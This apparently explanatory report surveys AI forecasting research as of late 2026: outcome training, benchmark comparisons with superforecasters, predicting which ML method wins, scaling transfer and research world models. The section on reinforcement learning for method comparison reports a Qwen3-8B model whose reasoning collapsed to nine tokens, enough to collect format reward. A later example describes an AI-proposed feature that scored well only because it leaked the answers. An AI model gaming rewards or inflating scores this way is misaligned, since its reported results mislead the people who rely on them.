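On the first test, the scaffold provided more than half of the gain from training, but on FutureX it provided only about a quarter. On both tests, switching to Claude Sonnet 4.6 without forecasting training improved results at least as much as training did. A developer who trains a forecaster may therefore find that the next general-purpose model does just as well without the training. To stay ahead, the developer would have to repeat the training on that model and get a similar gain. Most of the published gains are for small or mid-sized models, many of which were poor forecasters to begin with, so it is unclear how much the strongest models would improve.

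The model trained with Chandak and colleagues' method did slightly worse than the untrained model on the first test, although the confidence intervals overlap. This test required the model to search for itself, which it had not practised during training, and it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. A research forecaster trained on prepared summaries could similarly fail to look for earlier experiments.

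To find out what their training had taught the model, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, then had both models forecast from each set without searching. Using the trained model's articles instead of the untrained model's improved scores by 0.014 to 0.016. Using the trained model to make the forecasts improved scores by about 0.06 with either set of articles. So most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities, rather than from finding better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra also forecast slightly better from the trained model's articles.

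Without any articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than giving every answer the same probability. The trained model scored 0.765, about the same as equal probabilities would. Training had reduced its unfounded confidence, but the model had little ability to predict these events from general knowledge. If the same is true of research questions, a trained forecaster will depend heavily on reading earlier results.

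Training can also help more when the model has research to read. According to Afifi and colleagues, Mantic's researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions and raised its score slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. Training added 7 points on Metaculus's scale when the model had research to read, but only 3 points without it.

Someone else's forecast is often the most useful evidence. When Afifi and colleagues gave models the market price, Brier scores improved by 0.055 to 0.075 for the frontier models and by about 0.04 for the small model. These gains were several times as large as any training effect the team measured. With the price, every model scored close to the market, but none reliably beat it. A lab choosing its next experiment usually has no such price to consult.

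### Where AI forecasting stands at the end of 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on standard questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. The data could not rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that accuracy is equal.

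The comparison also relies on superforecasters' predictions, which the institute last collected in 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. It says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Software generates one kind from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and AI systems have an advantage on these because they can process a lot of data. The other kind comes from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often requires judgment about one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became one of the first to rank above the superforecasters on this second kind.

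*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes how much this shows. Some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are also mainly about data. Good Judgment adds that the leading systems may be partly copying market prices, and points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts in an earlier ForecastBench analysis correlated at 0.994 with those prices. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but Afifi and colleagues' results show how much difference access to a market price can make.

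Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by having people and AI systems, or bots, answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. In the individual rankings, professionals still took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring, and four of them beat every bot.

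Results from the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, are similar. In August 2026, with the summer tournament still unfinished, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, takes this as a sign that AI is close to top human performance, but compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. He works with Preseen, a company that builds one of the bots.

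These standings do not show how much outcome training contributed, because ForecastBench allows any combination of tools, training and scaffolds. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. Torchcast, whose systems led the benchmark's preliminary rankings in July, uses both its own trained models and commercial ones. General-purpose models trail such systems by only about six months, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). The improvement since 2025 is therefore evidence that language models can forecast well, but only weak evidence about this way of training them.

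### Does the skill carry over to other kinds of questions?

Chandak and colleagues found that training on world events had some benefits beyond forecasting them, which it would need to be of much use for research. After training, OpenForecaster-8B was better calibrated on three benchmarks that don't involve predicting the future: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). The model had no search results, so the improvement must have come from the training.

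Better calibration can reduce hallucination, where a model confidently makes something up. A developer can replace any answer the model considers less than 10% likely to be right with "I do not know". In an earlier version of their work, Chandak and colleagues report fewer hallucinations on SimpleQA after training. The model becomes better at recognising when it is likely to be wrong, without learning any new facts. A research assistant with that skill would be more honest about weak ideas, though not necessarily better at finding strong ones.

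The team also checked whether the model's forecasts of events up to 2028 were logically consistent. This is useful for questions that have not resolved yet, because a forecaster that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere. The paper reports improvements of 44% on one measure of consistency and 19% on another. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the same project, gives smaller overall improvements of 15% and 4%. Results improved on most of the individual checks, some by a lot, but got worse on a very simple one, which tests whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Violations of this rule increased by 46% on the first measure and 37% on the second.

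### Where forecasting skill breaks down

Conditional questions ask what will happen if something else happens first, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. They had no current measurement, but an experiment was under way. This weakness matters for research because choosing between experiments means asking what each would show if someone ran it.

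Forecasters have also done badly on AI progress itself. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. In September, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares many earlier predictions with what happened:

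| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A major unsolved mathematics problem | Around 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
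| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A good record on geopolitics evidently did not keep forecasters from underestimating progress. Todd says part of his own error came from not knowing whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

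There are two reasons not to count every row as a separate failure. The questions are linked, because faster progress than expected pushes nearly all of the answers the same way. Todd also scored the forecasts in October 2026, when a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high. But some of the misses are too large for this timing to explain, and Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. He adds that some experts still doubt there is a special problem with forecasting AI.

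A model trained on past outcomes could easily make the same mistake, since those outcomes would reflect the slower progress of earlier years. But choosing between experiments does not always require knowing how fast the field will move. If progress speeds up, two competing methods may both improve, and a forecaster that underestimated both scores could still be right about which method would score higher.

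## Can a model learn to predict which research method will work better?

In most tests of research forecasting, a model only has to predict which of two methods will score higher. It reads a research goal, defined by one or more benchmarks and their metrics, and descriptions of the two methods with all results removed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) gives the example of detecting attacks in heavy network traffic with few false alarms. One method learns what normal traffic looks like and flags everything else, and the other is a neural network that reads the traffic as a sequence. To choose well, a forecaster might consider how many labelled attacks are available to train the network and whether future attacks will resemble them.

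### How published results become questions

Papers contain huge numbers of comparisons between research methods, because a new method usually comes with a table comparing its results with those of older ones. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, introduced the first benchmark for predicting which method will work better. The team collected papers from major AI conferences and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract the goal, methods and scores, then summarise each method without its results. Papers often describe competing methods briefly or unfavourably, so the team based the summaries of those methods on the papers that introduced them.

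Each label names the method that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. If a paper compares two jailbreaking methods on three benchmarks and method A succeeds more often on two of them, the label is "A is better". The team dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks. Software can misread even a simple table, since a high attack success rate is good in a paper about attacks and bad in a paper about defences. Sixteen students therefore checked the test pairs against the original papers, and over four rounds of cross-checking the share of mislabelled examples fell from 11% to 2.5%. Nobody checked the training pairs this way, so more of their labels are probably wrong.

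Mule and colleagues took their 11,488 pairs from 724 leaderboards on the site Papers with Code, mostly for language tasks. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks methods from many papers on one benchmark. To avoid near-ties, they kept only pairs whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations of the scores on that leaderboard.

Both sources have flaws. Methods compared in a single paper are usually tested on the same data and settings, but the authors wanted one of them to win. Leaderboard scores usually come from each method's own authors, who worked to make it perform well, but one team may have used more data or a larger model than another.

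### Training on past comparisons

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of methods and gave it software that searched for related papers from before June 2024, the model's knowledge cutoff. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method came out after that date. Training raised accuracy from 52% to 77%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy only from 45% to 54%, possibly because that model had learned much less about recent research.

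This was supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce the correct answer, whereas the forecasting projects used reinforcement learning. The two are similar for a one-word answer, because supervised training then minimises −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the correct label. This is the logarithmic score from the section on training with its sign reversed, so the outcome still determines what the model learns. The main difference is that the model writes no reasoning before it answers. When the team trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, keeping only attempts that reached the right answer, accuracy was just 48%. The team suspects that a model guessing near chance often gets the right answer for bad reasons.

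Language models also tend to favour an option because of its position, so the team asked every question twice with the order reversed and counted an answer as correct only if it named the better method both times. Under this rule, the expected score from guessing depends on how the forecaster guesses. A forecaster that guesses afresh each time would score 25%, one that guesses once and keeps its answer would score 50%, and one that always picks the first option would score zero. The team described o3 and other leading models of the time as no better than random guessing because they scored around 50%. Some of these models may have had skill that their scores didn't show because their answers were inconsistent. If so, part of the gain from training came from making the answers consistent.

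To compare the system with people, the team gave 45 difficult pairs to 25 researchers. Five researchers answered each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority answer was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right for 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were known, gave 27 right answers. With 45 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the system's lead over the experts could be luck. The experts' lack of agreement is more informative. On average 75% of them sided with the majority, compared with the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

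The strictest test used unpublished ideas, so no model could have read about them. The ideas came from work by Si and colleagues, and researchers had already carried them out. The system predicted whether each idea beat its baseline, the standard method the idea was meant to improve on, and was right for 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Always choosing the baseline would have scored about the same as the system if about two thirds of the ideas had failed.

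A high score can also come from shortcuts, such as always choosing the newer method. The team found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older method had won. Adding the names of famous labs to the descriptions of losing methods did not mislead the system either. A language model then suggested hundreds of other possible shortcuts, and the team kept 289 testable ones. Accuracy averaged 68.5% on pairs where a shortcut pointed to the wrong method, compared with 81.3% where it pointed to the right one. The system therefore seems to rely somewhat on cues such as how complex or specialised a method is, but it still predicts fairly well when those cues point to the wrong method.

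### What reinforcement learning added

Mule and colleagues tried both kinds of training on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. They used the same rule about reversing the order, and tested the results on their own leaderboards, on leaderboards from other fields with results from 2024 onwards, and on a version of Jiaxin Wen and colleagues' test set:

| Model | Language leaderboards (869 pairs) | Other fields (705 pairs) | Jiaxin Wen and colleagues' pairs (1,750) |
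|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with reasoning | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Supervised training on labels | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |
| Example explanations, then reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| Example explanations, then reinforcement learning (Dr. GRPO) | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, untrained, high reasoning | 61.1% | 46.0% | not tested |

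DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO, and Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The model earned 3 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, with up to 1 more for using the right format. Unlike the Brier score, this reward does not depend on a stated probability, so it can't train the model to output a confidence level.

Reinforcement learning had mixed success in teaching the model to explain its choices. Without any example explanations, the model's reasoning grew very long late in training and then collapsed to nine tokens, just enough to earn the format points and give an answer. Its rewards soon returned to their earlier level, which suggests the reasoning had contributed little. When the team penalised short responses, the model repeated the same few sentences. Starting with 170 explanations taken from papers kept the reasoning coherent under DAPO,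 but under Dr. GRPO it often became superficial. For example, the model preferred a method because it was "more recent" even though the descriptions gave no dates.

The newer method won 55% of the pairs in this test and the older one won 21%. In the rest, both methods were from the same year. Always choosing the newer method and guessing consistently on the same-year pairs would score about 67%, more than GPT-5 did. The supervised model was right on 70% of the pairs that the older method won, where this rule would always fail, so it was not simply choosing the newer method. Rewording the descriptions of the winning methods did not reduce its accuracy either, so it probably wasn't relying on how enthusiastic the descriptions were.

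A more serious doubt is whether the skill works on new material. Mule and colleagues kept the test methods out of training but drew both sets from the same years, and Qwen3's training data, whose cutoff is unknown, may have included papers about some of the winning methods. In other fields, every trained model scored below 50%, the score a forecaster with no skill would get by guessing once and keeping its answer. These pairs were harder because the team had not removed near-ties. On the 52 pairs where all the papers were from 2025 or later, the best trained model got 30 right and GPT-5 got 25, but 52 pairs are too few to show which is better. The clearest sign of transfer is that one model trained with reinforcement learning scored 67.5% on Jiaxin Wen and colleagues' pairs, though two others trained that way did worse there than the supervised model.

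### What untrained models can do now

Models have improved since Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in 2025 that they did no better than chance. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on programs that AI agents had written for machine-learning competitions, so the outcomes came from actual runs and not from papers. On 18,438 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, where chance is 50%. Always picking the more complex program was right only 50.8% of the time. Accuracy dropped to 56.7% when the model saw only the task and the code, without a written description of the data. On longer lists, the model put the best program first only 31% of the time, and its rankings correlated weakly with the true ones, at 0.23.

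*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) asked the leading models of October 2026 to predict the size of an effect as well as its direction. The team began with working solutions to eight small tasks, such as classifying toxic comments and predicting taxi fares. Three models proposed and carried out 288 code changes, half meant to improve the score and half meant to look plausible but make it worse. Five models then read the code, its current score and each proposed change, and predicted the new score. To combine tasks with different metrics, the team divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the score changes on that task.

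The table shows results for the 269 changes with usable data. R² is the share of the variation in one set of numbers explained by a straight-line fit to the other, so 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Model | R² | Direction right | Share of the best idea's gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% | 0.57 |
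| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% | 0.21 |

The fourth column follows from a rule in the paper about choosing the idea with the highest prediction. The correlation between predictions and outcomes, r, is the square root of R². If predictions and outcomes both follow a bell curve, an idea whose prediction is z standard deviations above the mean will on average have an outcome r × z standard deviations above the mean. Among twenty ideas, the highest prediction is typically about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and so is the best outcome. Running the idea with the highest prediction therefore gains 1.87r standard deviations on average, compared with 1.87 for the best idea and zero for a random choice. The gain is a fraction r of the best idea's gain, however many ideas there are. With an R² of 0.49, r is 0.7,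 so the lab would get 70% of the best idea's gain.

Gains here are measured against the average idea, so if most ideas make things worse, 70% of the best gain may be no improvement. Real outcomes also don't follow a bell curve closely, since most changes had little effect and a few had a large one. The deliberately bad ideas probably made prediction easier by spreading out the outcomes, so a lab whose staff believe in all twenty of their candidates should expect a lower R². Assuming that every change did what its proposer intended would have given the right direction about 74% of the time, not far below Opus 5.5's 82%.

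The slope is the average predicted change for each standard deviation of real change. All five slopes are below 1, so every model underestimated large changes. When a score rose by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of about 1.2 on average. But an uncertain forecaster's predictions should be closer to the average than the outcomes are. If a forecaster's predictions are right on average at every size, its slope equals its R². Opus 5.5's slope is 0.61 and its R² is 0.49, so the real changes were on average about 80% (0.49/0.61) as large as predicted. Its predicted changes were slightly too large, and training on squared error would probably shrink them.

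Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. More reasoning helped the three strongest models, raising Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 at its lowest setting to 0.49 at its highest. None of the models that proposed changes was noticeably more optimistic about its own than about others', which is reassuring if a model is to rank its own proposals. But Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of the unpredicted variation may have been noise.

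These runs took at most 15 minutes, and predicting a large training run may be a different skill. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, the strongest models matched settings to finished training curves with 82–86% accuracy, but matches based on the models' own forecasts of the curves were close to chance. It is also unclear how much training would add now, because neither training study used a model as strong as Opus 5.5.

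### What published results hide

Training on published comparisons teaches a model to predict which method authors will report as better. This is often not the method that works better.

One problem is that failures rarely appear in print. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison from psychology in which positive results were reported by 96% of ordinary papers and 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. Nearly every method in a training set built from papers worked well enough to be published, so the model gets little practice at recognising ideas that researchers would try and then abandon. Many of a lab's twenty candidates will be ideas of that kind.

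Lee suspects that language models already overestimate success because they have read so many success stories, but has not tested this. There is some evidence of overestimation. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 leading models judge 1,099 machine-learning proposals and found them usually too optimistic, though compared with reviewers' scores rather than experimental outcomes. Bansal and colleagues saw no general optimism when models predicted the effects of specific code changes. Perhaps models are less prone to optimism when they see a concrete change and a current score than when they read a persuasive proposal.

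Authors also tend to put more effort into their own method than into its competitors. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers on using machine learning to solve equations for fluid flow. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 used a weak version of the standard method for comparison. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) describes the same pattern in research on choosing a model's input variables. New methods almost always win in the papers that introduce them, but results are mixed when independent researchers compare them.

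*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) examined 885 papers on learning from networks, such as molecules or social ties. It found that 67% of them reported a score for at least one method that was significantly below one another paper had already published for it. The share is high partly because the average paper contributed about 31 results, and some of the mismatches may come from different test conditions. But the gaps were often large. In 38.5% of cases, using the better score would have closed at least half the distance between the method and the best known result.

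A weak baseline can reverse the label for which method works better. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from studies in leading science journals that had introduced new deep learning methods. They had Claude Opus 5 write a baseline for each, limited to ordinary processors and 30 minutes of running time. On 12 of the tasks, the typical baseline matched or beat the published method. The agent could usually see the score it had to beat, but not the test answers.

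In other cases the winner stays the same and only the margin shrinks. Researchers have often claimed that new optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, are 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Kaiyue Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) attributes much of the claimed speedup to unequal tuning. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the speedup was only 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. A label that records only the winner would still be right, but a lab deciding whether to switch needs to know the margin.

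A test set from the same literature can't reveal these problems, because its labels have the same bias. Suppose fair tuning would reverse 15% of published comparisons. A model that predicted every published label correctly would score 100% on the test but pick the better method in only 85% of comparisons. It would outscore a model that always picked the better method.

Developers can avoid much of this by using complete records of experiments, including the failures, as Zheng and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues did. They could also have an agent build a strong baseline for each published comparison and relabel the pair. Both options need few resources for small tasks but many for large ones.

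Even a fair comparison shows only which method is better on a particular benchmark. Mule and colleagues mention an audio model that ranked first on one sound-classification benchmark and much lower on another, so the same pair of methods can have opposite labels on different benchmarks. A higher score also may not reflect a better method. One task in Bansal and colleagues' study was to predict which online requests for free pizza would succeed. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column showing whether the name of the person who gave the pizza was known. Opus 5.5 predicted that this would raise the score by 2.96 standard deviations, and it rose by 2.75. The forecast was accurate, but the column helps only because it reveals many of the answers, and nobody would have that information when a request was first posted.

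Some research has no winner to predict. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues excluded papers that aimed to understand or rethink something rather than raise a score, so their model was not trained to judge whether such work was worth doing.

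## Can it predict whether a method will hold at another scale or in another setup?

Labs test most ideas on small models because training large ones costs too much. If one of the lab's twenty candidates improves a model with 100 million parameters, the lab still has to decide whether to use it in a model a hundred times the size, perhaps trained on different data. A method's advantage in one setup may shrink, disappear or reverse in another, so the forecaster has to predict how it will change, not just which of two methods wins in a fixed setup.

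The simplest forecast is that the small-scale result will carry over, so a trained forecaster is only useful if it can beat that rule.

### How Muon's advantage changed with scale

Muon is an optimiser that updates each matrix of a model's parameters as a whole, while the standard AdamW adjusts every parameter separately. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues found that the best optimisers, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters. The speedup fell to only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size they trained. Extrapolating from curves fitted to 16 runs, they predicted that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Muon was the best optimiser with up to four times the standard amount of data for a model's size, but two others overtook it at eight times.

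Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found no such decline. Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as they adjusted the learning rate and other settings to the size of the model. With the wrong adjustments, the speedup quickly vanished. Slightly poor tuning can cancel a speedup of this size because loss, the model's prediction error, falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 0.02/0.05, or 40%, in compute.

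Later work also suggests that the decline came from the recipe. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) kept the overall size of each parameter matrix constant during training. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW needed 20–30% more data than this version of Muon to reach the same loss, but only about 10% more than ordinary Muon. The new version also beat AdamW at 8 billion. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW in a model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active at a time, using larger batches of data. Neither study repeated the setup behind the 7-billion extrapolation, so they don't refute it. But a lab that had dropped Muon because of that forecast would probably have missed a useful method.

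An advantage can also grow with scale. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a change to one of Muon's settings and finds that about 90% of the reported gain disappears in small models once the baseline is tuned equally carefully. The remainder grows from about 10% to 21% of the original gain as active parameters increase eightfold.

The answer also depends on whether a comparison gives each method equal data or equal training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every comparison with equal data, but AdamW did better on language models with equal training time, because Muon's calculations took over half of that time. A question about whether Muon works at scale has to specify the model size, data, tuning and what the comparison holds equal. Without these details, a training set could contain the same question with opposite answers.

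### Learning from cheap runs to predict expensive ones

Researchers usually predict the results of large runs with a scaling law, a formula fitted to smaller ones. The best-known is the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Researchers estimate the other five values from small runs. One of these, E, is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. To compare two methods, researchers can fit a law to each and see whether the curves cross. But this takes several well-tuned runs of each method, so it can't predict how a method that nobody has run will perform.

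In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to predict how far a run's final loss would be from the value given by the Chinchilla law. The model made each prediction from the run's full settings, such as its optimiser, learning rate and batch size. They trained it on 3,225 runs of models with fewer than 430 million parameters. On 1,109 runs of larger models, using up to ten times as much compute as any run in the training set, the fine-tuned model's average error was 20–40% lower than the law's.

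This is direct evidence that training on small-scale outcomes can improve forecasts at a larger scale. But the Chinchilla law gives the same forecast for every run with the same N and D, however badly tuned, so the model could beat it just by recognising poor settings. The model was only about as good as a purpose-built formula at choosing the best learning rate and batch size. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that it could extrapolate to a completely new architecture or dataset.

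*AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning for a similar purpose. Its agent chose settings for four kinds of experiment, including the mix of training data and the shape of the network. The agent could try up to five settings, revising its choice after each result. The results came from a table of finished runs, so the team could calculate rewards without training more models. The closer all of the agent's choices came to the best available result, the higher the reward.

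The agent trained on experiments that needed less compute and was tested on ones with up to 7 billion parameters or 20 billion tokens. Its regret, the gap between the best setting it found and the best known one, fell from 0.247 to 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning alone lowered it only to 0.190. The rest of the improvement came from first training the model to imitate successful attempts.

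In one test, the untrained model reasoned that more data calls for a higher learning rate and chose the highest available. The trained model accounted for the larger model size, which calls for a lower rate, and got a result 0.67% better. When Guo and colleagues trained an agent only on experiments whose best settings were the worst ones at the larger scale, it did worse. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested whether a kind of method missing from the training runs would still work at a larger scale.

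### Research world models

A research world model predicts what a proposed change will do to an experiment before anyone runs it. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this idea in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), using records of 2,653 experiments that took a total of 171,862 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 65 hours each. The experiments came from nine environments, each with its own starting model, recipe, budget and test. Six environments involved training language models from scratch, two improving finished models at mathematics or code, and one making a model run faster. Each record describes the environment, the change to the code or settings, and the measured gain or loss.

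Wang and colleagues put these records in the prompt of Claude Opus 5 and asked it to predict the effects of new changes. They did not train any weights, so the study shows how well a model can use records in its prompt, not what it could learn by training on them.

They measured rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the changes matches the real order and 0 if the two are unrelated. Records from the same environment raised the average from 0.51 to 0.77 across five environments. In a harder test, the model received 244 records from four environments and had to rank 71 changes in a fifth. The team removed those changes and near-duplicates of them from the records. The average still rose, from 0.63 to 0.73:

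| Target environment | Rank correlation, no records | With records from elsewhere | Nearest-neighbour method | Regret, no records | Regret with records from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.0043 | 0.0022 |
| OLMo3-190M | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 |
| Qwen3 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 |
| Marin | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 |
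| Nanochat | 0.57 | 0.71 | −0.17 | 0.0049 | 0.0022 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.0025 | 0.0012 |

The improvements in rank correlation for OLMo3-190M and Marin could be due to chance, since their 95% intervals include zero. The records also helped less with predicting the size of an effect than with predicting the ranking. The average error fell by only 7%, and for OLMo3-190M it rose.

Regret in this table is the gain lost when the three changes chosen from sixteen don't include the best one. It is given in bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Records from other environments cut the average regret by 52%, and records from the same environment cut it by 58%. The 52% cut is a reduction of only 0.0013, which is less than the typical variation between repeated runs of the same recipe (standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.006). The reduction is small because, before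 Opus 5 saw any records, its general knowledge had already removed over three quarters of the 0.0111 regret that random choice would give.

The nearest-neighbour method in the table predicts a change's effect from the most similar changes in the records, much like the rule that results carry over. It failed badly on Nanochat, whose standard recipe already used Muon. For one variant of Muon, it predicted a gain of 0.018 because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, but the variant worsened the score by 0.036. Opus 5 predicted without any records that the variant would worsen the score by 0.035, so in this case knowledge of how the change would interact with the recipe helped, rather than the records.

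Records can mislead a language model too. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol 100 records, and it predicted that another change to Nanochat's optimiser would help, but the change did harm. GPT-6 Sol's forecasts were meant to be the rewards for training a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose improvements, so the team regularly ran some of the most promising proposals and added the results to the records.

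This training carried over to a new setup. Lin and colleagues left experiments on Qwen3 models out of one version's training data, then ran its proposals on that family. Its proposals gained an average of 0.054 bits per byte, compared with 0.022 for GPT-6 Sol with records in its prompt. The trained model did better from only 62.5% of the starting points, so some large wins must account for much of its lead.

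The tests between environments by Wang and colleagues provide little evidence about whether knowledge carries over to a much larger model, because all five targets had roughly 100 to 190 million parameters. They do show whether it carries over to a different recipe.

Access to records seems to have mattered more than the choice of model. On OLMo3-100M, thirteen language models had rank correlations between −0.36 and 0.62 without records, and between 0.64 and 0.90 with records from the same environment. Without records, longer reasoning raised Opus 5's correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. Wang and colleagues suggest next training world models on such records and comparing them, in new environments, with models that only read the records.

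### Forecasting the rest of a training run

A lab can also start a run and predict the outcome from its first results. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* tests this on 682 public training runs. The forecaster sees the first 20% of each run, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicts the rest. A skill score of 1 means the forecast is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than repeating the last observed value.

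| Forecaster | Loss curves | Reinforcement learning rewards | Runs shared by the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Best curve-fitting program | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Curve-fitting programs use only the numbers recorded so far. They do almost as well as the best language models on loss curves, which are usually smooth, but much worse on rewards, which are noisy. The publicly shared runs were hard for every method, mainly because their logs contained few measurements. No method reliably identified failing runs in advance. Even shortly before a failure, the best language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one only about 73% of the time.

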